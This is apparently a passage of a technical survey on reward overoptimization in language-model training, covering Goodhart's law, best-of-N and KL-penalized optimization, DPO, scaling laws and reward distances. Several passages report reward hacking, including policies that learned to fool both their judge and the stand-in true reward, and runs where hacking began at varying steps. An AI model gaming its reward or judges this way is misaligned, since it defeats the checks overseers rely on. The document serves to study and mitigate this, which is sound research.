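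The bound on the angle is probably the bigger problem. A commenter on a blog post about the research, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that proxies usually fail because they stop resembling the true goal in new situations. A bounty on dead snakes tracked what the British wanted until people began to farm snakes. The reply is that the angle counts every state and action equally, however rarely they are visited, so a reward that looks accurate on familiar behaviour can still be at a large angle from the true reward. That makes the theory consistent, but it also means that data from familiar behaviour can't establish the bound. In the running example, C correlates almost perfectly with A under the reference policy, yet it is 25° from A, no closer than B is.

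### One path for each policy order

Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the shaping term is perpendicular to the polytope. Projecting the reward onto the polytope's directions removes this term and, as Karwowski and colleagues note, nothing else. S′-redistribution has no effect here because R(s, a) is already an average over next states. Two rewards with the same policy order therefore have the same direction after projection and differ at most in length.

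Reward D is four times reward A, so exact steepest ascent follows the same path on both. But if the speed of ascent is proportional to the slope, as in gradient ascent, a fixed training time stops the two at different points. In the three-answer example, where the polytope is a triangle, 0.6 units of time from the reference policy raises the probability of the excellent answer to 31% under A and 91% under D. The angle rule stops both at the same policy, because multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies both sides of the rule's inequality by the same constant.

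Optimizing rewards that agree less closely moves the policy away from the reference policy in different directions. The table shows where each path first meets an edge of the triangle. The last reward in the table gives 0.5 for poor, 0 for fair and 1 for excellent, and shares only its optimum with A.

| Reward | Poor | Fair | Excellent | Average of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
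| B | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| C | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Same optimum only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

All these paths end at the excellent answer, and the average of A rises along each. For B and C, this happens because they rank the answers in the same order as A. On every stretch, some answers still have nonzero probability, and each one's probability changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the unweighted average proxy reward of those answers. The true return therefore changes in proportion to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards over those answers, which can't be negative if both rank them alike. So in a one-step task, a proxy that ranks every answer correctly never lowers the true return along this path.

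Softmax training doesn't have this protection. Suppose one fair answer has a probability of 0.6, a thousand poor answers share 0.3, and a thousand excellent answers share 0.1. The average of B is 0.16, which is higher than the fair answer's reward, so training on B pushes that answer down. It pushes the fair answer much harder than any other because the fair answer is so likely. Three quarters of the lost probability goes to poor answers. The average of A starts at 0.4 and falls immediately, although A and B rank all the answers alike. Another commenter on the blog post doubts that reinforcement learning on language models resembles ascent in occupancy space. This example supports the doubt, as does the long stall at the fair answer when a softmax policy trains on A, since steepest ascent in the triangle raises the excellent answer from the start.

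### When true reward can turn only once

Best-of-N is a simpler method, controlled by a single number. Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about methods of this kind. Let u be an answer's percentile under the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let p_θ(u) be the density of percentiles when the control is set to θ. The theorem requires that raising θ always shifts weight from lower to higher percentiles, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u. The derivative of ln p_θ(u) with respect to θ must also be continuous and increasing in u. They conclude that, under these conditions, the average of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as θ rises or changes direction exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising.

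This claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N.

| N | 1 | 3 | 25 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.95 |

It turns twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with θ.

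A corrected version needs a condition on the true reward. Write t(u) for the average true reward at percentile u. Under best-of-N, the average true reward is f(N) = ∫ t(u) N u^(N−1) du. Integrating by parts and differentiating gives

f′(N) = ∫ u^N ln(1/u) t′(u) du.

Each rise in t adds to f′ and each fall subtracts from it, with more of the weight at high percentiles as N grows. f′ can't change sign more often than t′ does. This follows from the variation-diminishing property, which *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (Yu, 2011) uses to study the shapes of distributions. So if t rises to one peak and then falls, f has at most one peak. If t turns twice, as in the example, f may turn twice.

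For other families, the property depends on total positivity, a condition on determinants made from the densities. *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (Derbazi, 2025) shows that, for sequences, preserving a single peak requires total positivity of order three and preserving m peaks requires order 2m + 1. Khalaf and colleagues assume only order two. Best-of-N and the tilted policy satisfy the condition at every order, so both turn at most once when t has a single peak. A monotone transformation of the proxy can move the tilted policy's peak to a different penalty weight, but it can't create a second peak because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

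At least for best-of-N, t with several prompts is the average over prompts at each percentile. One prompt may have its good answers in the middle of the proxy's range and another at the very top, which is enough to produce two turns. The theorem also doesn't cover gradient training, because its path is generally not one of these families.

Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds where f′ is zero. In one of their examples, t is proportional to u^12(1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. The average true reward is then proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)), which is highest at N = 12 and N = 13. If the curve has two peaks, however, a search for a zero of f′ may find the lower peak or the dip between them. In the two-band example, stopping at the first peak would give 0.63 instead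 of 0.95.

### Steps, distance or measured reward

Stopping after a fixed number of steps is the easiest rule to apply, but the same number of steps produces a different amount of optimization whenever the reward's scale or the learning rate changes. The rule is also unreliable when the setup stays the same. In *SimHack* (2026), which covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with 33 training recipes, the step at which reward hacking began depended on the recipe, chance, and how prone the model was to hacking at the start. Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start sooner, so a limit tuned on one recipe may be too late for another.

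Stopping at a fixed KL divergence removes the effect of scale when two rewards lead the policy along the same path, as A and D do on one prompt. It doesn't remove differences between paths, and the KL value alone doesn't show where true reward starts to fall. In the square, a limit of 0.37 nats from the uniform starting policy stops ascent at (1, 0.67), where it should. But a designer would need to know where the path turns to choose that limit, and the same limit would lose reward if the true return were 1.8x + 2.6y.

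Measuring true reward during training shows directly when to stop, but it requires collecting those measurements. *EvalStop* (2026) simulates a platform that trains many models and stops runs based on their scores on separate evaluations. Of the runs it flagged, 98% were overoptimizing, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point flagged far too many healthy runs, while a rule based on a plateau in the training loss missed about half the bad ones. Real training runs may have noisier scores than simulated ones. When true reward can't be measured often enough, stopping at a warning sign may work instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when a detector found signs of reward hacking gave higher win rates than using a KL penalty.

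The angle rule could also determine when to measure the true reward, which is hard to measure. Karwowski and colleagues propose optimizing the proxy until the rule's stopping point, using measurements of the true reward to improve the proxy and tighten the bound on the angle, and then resuming optimization. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if the bound shrinks to zero as the measurements accumulate. They have not tested it on a large model.

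## How true reward rises and falls with optimization

To find where true reward peaks, researchers have to measure it repeatedly as optimization continues. If the true reward is what people prefer, each measurement requires many new human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided collecting these comparisons by using a large reward model in place of people.

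### A reward model in place of people

In this design, researchers define the score of one large reward model as the true reward. They use that model to label pairs of answers, train smaller reward models on the labels, and optimize a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy. The large model then scores the optimized policy's answers. Since the true reward is a program, measuring it takes only computing time.

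Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. The true reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons, always labelled the answer with the higher true reward as better, and kept 10% for testing. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, optimized with PPO or best-of-N. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the true reward to a variance of 1.

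Noise-free labels like these determine how answers rank but not how far apart their scores are. Gao and colleagues corrected each proxy's overall scale after the experiments, using labels that included the large model's confidence. They expected scale to have made little or no difference to the results, because best-of-N ignores it and Adam, the optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. But a single scale factor can't correct the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

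### The two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gain in true reward closely followed

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. A term proportional to d is natural here, since the largest possible gain in a normally distributed reward is also proportional to √KL.

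The best-of-N gain peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the KL is a²/(4b²) and the gain is a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain is a parabola in d, so it returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak KL.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b − b log d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). At that point a − b log d equals b, so the gain is b e^(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL. The next table uses made-up constants to show how sensitive the peaks are to b.

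| Method | a | b | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.6 | 0.12 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-N | 0.6 | 0.06 | 25 | 1.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.15 | 403 | 3.01 |

With best-of-N, halving b moves the peak in true reward from 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach, to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. That is too many to draw in practice, so a designer would only see true reward rise. With reinforcement learning, cutting b by a quarter doubles the peak gain.

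Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data. They settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric explanation of the fall in true reward doesn't predict either formula.

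Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would reduce the gain in true reward but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline, and most of b, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They suggest that noise lowers a. This interpretation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

### What moves the peak

Under best-of-N, a and b both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted all the proxies, and b was smaller for larger proxies. With larger proxies, true reward therefore peaked at a higher value and at a larger KL divergence.

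More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more data helped more than repeating the same data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes lowered the loss to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues, who tested only these two sizes, had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner.

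Their formula also gives an estimate of the value of retraining the proxy during training. Suppose a designer splits a run into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a newly trained proxy. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

The new labels therefore add b d log k to the gain. For the third row of the table above, two rounds covering the same total distance would raise the gain from 1.48 to 2.50. Under the formula, the gain grows without limit as the number of rounds k increases, because the slope at zero is infinite, so the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

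Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other models and kinds of reward. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it using PPO, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model as the proxy reward and a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the true reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

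Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the true reward and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores directly. Every policy trained on these judges eventually overoptimized, though larger judges generally delayed the decline in true reward and raised its peak. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

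Combining several proxies may reduce the decline in true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that performance stayed close to its best over 10,000 PPO steps with ensembles of small reward models, a small KL penalty and 25% label noise.

The weakness of the design is that the substitute for true reward is itself a reward model. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies' scores from the substitute, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising. But the best-scoring policy had learned to fool both gpt-oss-120b and the judge it was trained on. A curve that never falls can therefore mean that the proxy and the supposed true reward share a flaw.

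### One proxy, two optimizers

The same proxy can produce quite different true-reward curves under different optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise true reward and to overoptimize. The KL of best-of-N grows roughly as log N, while the KL of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. A policy can also increase its KL through changes that affect neither reward, such as a preference between two equally good phrasings. KL is therefore useful for tracking how much a single method has optimized, but poor for comparing methods.

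The two methods look more alike when true reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to get the same true reward, but it then reached a higher peak in true reward.

A KL penalty could in principle achieve more than early stopping does. With reward A as both proxy and true reward, the tilted policy at β = 0.25 has an average reward of 0.49 at a KL of 0.58 nats. Gradient training without a penalty, stopped at the same KL, has an average reward of only 0.46, because it has raised the probability of the fair answer while doing little to raise that of the excellent one.

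Gao and colleagues found that with a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but its true reward at that KL was not measurably better. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve of true reward against KL. The extra proxy reward seems to have come from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy.

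Later results are mostly consistent with this. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and none prevented overoptimization. Raychev and colleagues used online DPO, which repeatedly draws two answers from the current policy, has a judge pick the better one, and trains on that choice. They measured true reward in Elo points, a rating based on pairwise wins. The weakest penalty they tried (0.002) gave the highest peak, about 1,120 points, while the strongest (0.1) gave a peak below 400. In those runs, the strong penalty probably limited the policy well before the proxy's errors became a problem.

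Ackermann and colleagues, however, found that resetting the reference policy worked better than weakening the penalty. This suggests that the form of a penalty can matter as well as where it stops training. They also note that some recent work drops the penalty altogether when simple rules check the answers.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO in its original form trains on a fixed set of comparisons and has no separate reward model. It turns the formula for the tilted policy around. Any policy π is the tilted policy for the reward

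r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

plus any constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implicit reward into the usual loss for training reward models, so that fitting people's choices and training the policy become a single step.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights. As a substitute for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

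Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With weak penalties, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a Gemma 2 model trained on a different dataset.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as that curve. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't distinguish between these two formulas.

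Overoptimization means something different in DPO. At every point in training, the policy is exactly the tilted policy for its own implicit reward, so further training changes the proxy and the policy together rather than optimizing a fixed proxy harder. Within each model size, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had no clear relationship with the win rate.

One reason is that the comparisons leave much of the implicit reward undetermined. Suppose there are three answers, equally likely under the reference policy. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss depends only on the relative odds of the first two answers. It is as low for a policy that splits its answers evenly between those two as for one that almost always gives the third and splits the rest evenly. Rafailov and colleagues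 trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree, and all three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead ask how much true reward any method could gain from a given number of comparisons and a given KL budget.

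Their model has a large pool of possible answers. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible, meaning relevant to it, with probability p. The dataset contains the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The base policy picks an admissible answer without using any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. An informed policy sees the comparisons and may move an average of at most K nats from the base policy. Its average gain Δ over μ then satisfies

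Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain once by K and once by M. For the first bound, take any positive number t. A standard inequality limits how far the average of a quantity can rise when its distribution moves by K nats:

tΔ ≤ K + log E₀[exp(t(R − μ))],

where R is the true reward of the chosen answer and E₀ is the average under the base policy. Because the base policy ignores rewards, R is normal under it, and the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

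For the second bound, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM are admissible on average. An answer that nobody compared still has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best admissible answer among those compared. The expected maximum of that many normal variables satisfies the same kind of inequality, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

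Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. The data limit the gain to 2.27 with 600 comparisons and to 4.17 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The data limit becomes tighter than the KL limit at 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and at 8.7 nats with 300,000. Best-of-N reaches these KL values with about 34 and 16,000 draws, so the useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

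Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this upper bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking, and choose the best of as many admissible answers as the KL budget allows. For large budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√M)}), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. When the labels are noisy, the upper bound still holds and a policy can still achieve the same growth rate, with a constant that depends on the noise.

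The theorem explains why true reward can plateau but not why it can fall. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Every policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so a larger KL budget can't reduce the expected gain. True reward can fall only if the proxy overrates some of the answers that optimization favours.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family as the true reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000 (300 for each of 1,000 prompts). They ran best-of-N for N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers each, and recorded the highest average true reward each proxy reached.

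They also tested tilted policies, which they built without training by reweighting the same 8,192 answers to each prompt by the exponential of the proxy reward. A tilted policy therefore couldn't give an answer outside the sample or move more than 9 nats from it, so the results don't cover gradient training, which can reach answers that the reference policy would almost never write.

For each setting, they fitted four curves to the peak gains at ten dataset sizes. Each curve was a constant plus a multiple of √log M, log M, √M or M. The table gives the share of variation that each curve explained in seven of their ten settings. With noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones.

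| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
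| 4B | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the other three settings, all with noise-free labels, √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. With noise-free labels, the two larger proxies favour √log M by a statistically significant margin. For the smallest proxy the two are statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. They are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, departing from it by at most about 4% of its range.

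The fits have a free constant and a free slope, so they test the shape of the bound but not its size. The experiment increased M by adding prompts while keeping the number of comparisons per prompt fixed, so part of the gain may come from more varied prompts. The true rewards were not normally distributed on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The predicted shape fitted anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on the assumption of normality.

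### Ranking errors and spacing

None of these experiments compares proxies that rank answers identically. Proxies that differ in size or amount of training data make different ranking errors, and they may also leave different gaps between answers' scores. Under reinforcement learning, either difference could change the curve of true reward.

Best-of-N uses only the proxy's ranking, so every fall in true reward in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curves must come from answers that the proxy ranked in the wrong order. But ranking errors don't always cause a fall. The ideal proxy in the proof by Aouad and colleagues makes many of them, because it gives the same score to every answer that nobody compared, yet drawing more answers doesn't lower the expected true reward of the chosen answer.

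Online DPO also ignores the spacing between rewards, since the judge only picks the better of two answers. Raychev and colleagues used it in their main comparison, with a 32-billion-parameter judge of short stories as the true reward. They trained some smaller judges to answer immediately and others to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak true reward. Similarly, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3% accuracy.

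Differences in spacing can't explain these results. More likely, some errors do more damage than others, especially errors on the new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes. The trainer also discarded any pair for which the judge's choice flipped when the two answers swapped places, so the judges may have left different pairs for training. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and that the large judge answered immediately, which may have favoured judges that did the same. When they asked another model to compare stories from the best policies, it chose those from policies trained with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to show which were better.

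Which of two proxies is better can also change during a run. Raychev and colleagues compared a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with the same model before that training. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the original model was at 542. The trained judge was therefore the better choice for a run that stopped at its peak, but not for one that continued to step 460.

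An experiment could isolate the effect of spacing by applying several increasing functions to one proxy's scores and measuring true reward at matched KL throughout training. Best-of-N would give the same curve for every function, which would be a useful check. Repeated reinforcement learning runs could then show how much a and b change when the ranking stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues' work with rank-preserving powers and Wang and colleagues' work with the log-sigmoid come closest, but neither study fitted these curves.

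## Measuring whether two rewards are close enough

Several measures compare two rewards without a training run, so a designer can check whether a proxy is good enough before training on it. Each measure is designed to leave out some kinds of difference, which is safe only if those differences don't affect the optimizer.

### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

In 2021, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between rewards. In 2024, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proposed STARC, a family of distances for use when the environment is known. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank policies in the same order.

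1. Put each reward into a standard form that removes shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π, work out the expected return V^π(s) from each state, and use E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s).
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the corridor, let π be the policy that always moves right. Under the original reward, moving left in state 1 has a standard value of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Under the reward shaped with Φ = −V, the same move earns 0.171, but every V^π(s) is twice as large. The standard value is still 0.171 + 0.9 × 1.62 − 1.8 = −0.171.

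With one prompt, we can take π to be the policy that gives every answer equally often, so the first step subtracts the average of the rewards. For poor, fair and excellent answers, rewards A and D both become (−0.71, 0, 0.71), B becomes (−0.47, −0.34, 0.81), and C becomes (−0.81, 0.34, 0.47). B and C are each 0.43 from A, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

EPIC also removes shaping and scale, but it averages over states and actions drawn from fixed distributions, so it doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities. Because it doesn't use those probabilities, it can't remove S′-redistribution. In the parcel example, the EPIC distance between the delivery reward and the flat payment is greater than zero, although they have the same policy order.

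### How much a small distance guarantees

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d limits how much harm a proxy can do. Let J₁ be the true return and J₂ the proxy return. If changing from policy π₁ to policy π₂ doesn't lower J₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × d × (max J₁ − min J₁),

where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also prove a converse. For some smaller constant, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least that constant times d times the range of J₁.

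To derive the upper bound for a single prompt, let u₁ and u₂ be the standardized rewards, and let v = π₁ − π₂ be the differences between the two policies' answer probabilities. Since the change doesn't lower the proxy return, u₂ · v is at most zero. The true loss, u₁ · v, is therefore at most (u₁ − u₂) · v, which is at most d times the length of v. That length is at most √2. With three answers, the range of a standardized reward is at least 1.22, so U is √2/1.22 ≈ 1.15.

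For A and B, the bound is 1.15 × 0.43, or about half of A's range. The worst-case loss is 0.4. It comes from switching from a policy that always gives the fair answer to one that gives the excellent answer 10% of the time and the poor answer otherwise. B rates those two policies equally.

The guarantee covers any optimizer that ends with at least as much proxy return as it started with, however early it stops. It doesn't imply that the optimizer will make progress. In the corridor, the original reward and the one shaped with Φ = −V are at distance zero, but the one-step planner does badly under the shaped reward because it fails to find the best policy.

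The guarantee is also weak when there are many answers. With n answers to a prompt, U is about √(n/2), or 707 for a million. Suppose half of the million answers are good and half are bad, and the proxy's only mistake is to rate one bad answer slightly above all the good ones. The distance is about 0.002 and the proxy misranks about two pairs in a million, but the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives that bad answer.

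### Correlation under the reference policy

Most possible texts are nonsense, so a distance that weights all texts equally mostly measures how well two rewards agree on nonsense. Correlation under the reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues use in their definition of hacking, weights each answer by how often that policy gives it. In a task with several steps, the weights are discounted visits to state-action pairs. Correlation is unaffected by scale and constant shifts but depends on spacing. Ranking accuracy depends only on order, so A, B, C and D all have perfect accuracy against one another.

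The weakness of correlation is that it tells us little about answers that the reference policy seldom gives. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* shows how much it can guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. If a policy π has an average proxy reward of m, its gain in true reward is at least

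ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²),

where χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1 measures how far π has moved. The χ² term grows very quickly when π favours answers that were rare.

With A as the true reward and C as the proxy, ρ is 0.985. At a penalty weight of β = 0.25, the bound guarantees that the policy trained on C gains at least 0.285 in true reward, and it actually gains 0.293. The policy that always gives the excellent answer has a χ² of 99. It gains 0.795, but the bound only guarantees that it loses no more than 0.07. Another reward equally correlated with C rates the excellent answer slightly below the reference policy's average, and the correlation alone can't rule out that reward as the true one.

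### The loss under a KL penalty

For KL-penalized training, we can calculate the cost of using the wrong reward exactly. Let h be the true reward and f the reward used in its place, and let π_h and π_f be their tilted policies. As shown earlier, any policy π scores β ln Z_h − β KL(π‖π_h) on the penalized objective for h, where Z_h is the normalizer of π_h. The best possible score is β ln Z_h, which π_h achieves. Training on f produces π_f, so the loss is

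β KL(π_f‖π_h).

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study how to correct a proxy before training on it. The table compares the formula with the other measures, with A as the true reward.

| Measure | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Correlation under the reference policy | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
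| Loss at β = 0.25 | 0.477 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.124 |

At β = 0.25, C is a better substitute for A than B is. At β = 0.1, B is much better, because the weaker penalty allows A's policy to give the excellent answer 79% of the time, while C's policy still gives the fair answer 93% of the time. Any single measure of closeness that ignores the strength of the penalty would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases.

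D has the largest loss at β = 0.25, although it has the same policy order as A. Not training would lose only 0.143. But D's policy has an average true reward of 0.994, compared with 0.493 for the policy trained on A. D's loss is large because the formula counts every nat of movement away from the reference model as harm. This makes sense if the designer wants to preserve something about the reference model. If the penalty is only a precaution against errors in the proxy, the formula overstates the harm. In either case, rescaling D removes the loss.

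When the penalty is strong and f is scaled well, the loss depends on the correlation ρ between f and h. Dandapanthula and colleagues write the KL divergence as a weighted average of the variance of h − f under the tilted policies for blends of f and h. With a large β, all of these policies are close to the reference policy, so the loss is about Var(h − f)/(2β), with the variance taken under the reference policy. Scaling f to minimize this loss reduces it to about (1 − ρ²)Var(h)/(2β). Training on h would gain about Var(h)/(2β), so training on the scaled f loses about 1 − ρ² of that gain.

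The approximation puts that share at 50% for B and 3% for C. At β = 0.25, with each reward at its best scale, the actual shares are 47% for B and 13% for C. The approximation already underestimates C's share because the policy has moved towards answers that had little weight in the correlation.

### Choosing which answers to check

In practice, the designer doesn't know h and has to estimate the proxy's error from a limited number of expert labels. The usual approach is to label answers from the current model. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that shows when this is a bad idea. If the labelled answers come from a distribution q, then

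loss ≤ (1/(2β)) × (coverage factor) × Var_q(h − f).

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between the probability that any of those blended policies gives an answer and the probability that q gives it.

Suppose A is the true reward, B is the proxy, and β is 0.25. If the labels come from the reference policy, the variance of the error is 0.038. But the policy trained on B gives the excellent answer 32 times as often as the reference policy, so the coverage factor is 32 and the bound is 2.4, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. If the labels come from the policy trained on B, the variance is 0.036 and the coverage factor is 2.1. The bound drops to 0.15, and the true loss is 0.077.

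A designer who plans to correct the proxy doesn't know which policy the corrected version will produce, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a whole set of plausible rewards around the current proxy. For each answer, they take the highest probability that any of the corresponding tilted policies assigns to it, and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. They call the result the envelope and prove that it has the smallest worst-case coverage factor. It resembles the policy trained on the uncorrected proxy, with extra weight on that policy's rarer answers. To sample from the envelope, they draw answers from that policy and keep each with a probability that is higher for rarer answers.

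Their simplest example has one good answer and K bad ones that the proxy overrates. The base model gives a bad answer with a small total probability ε. If ε is 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred labeled answers include no bad ones, and the proxy then looks perfect. Finding all the bad answers takes on the order of (K/ε) log K labels when sampling from the base model but only K log K when sampling from the envelope, and no sampling method can do substantially better than the envelope.

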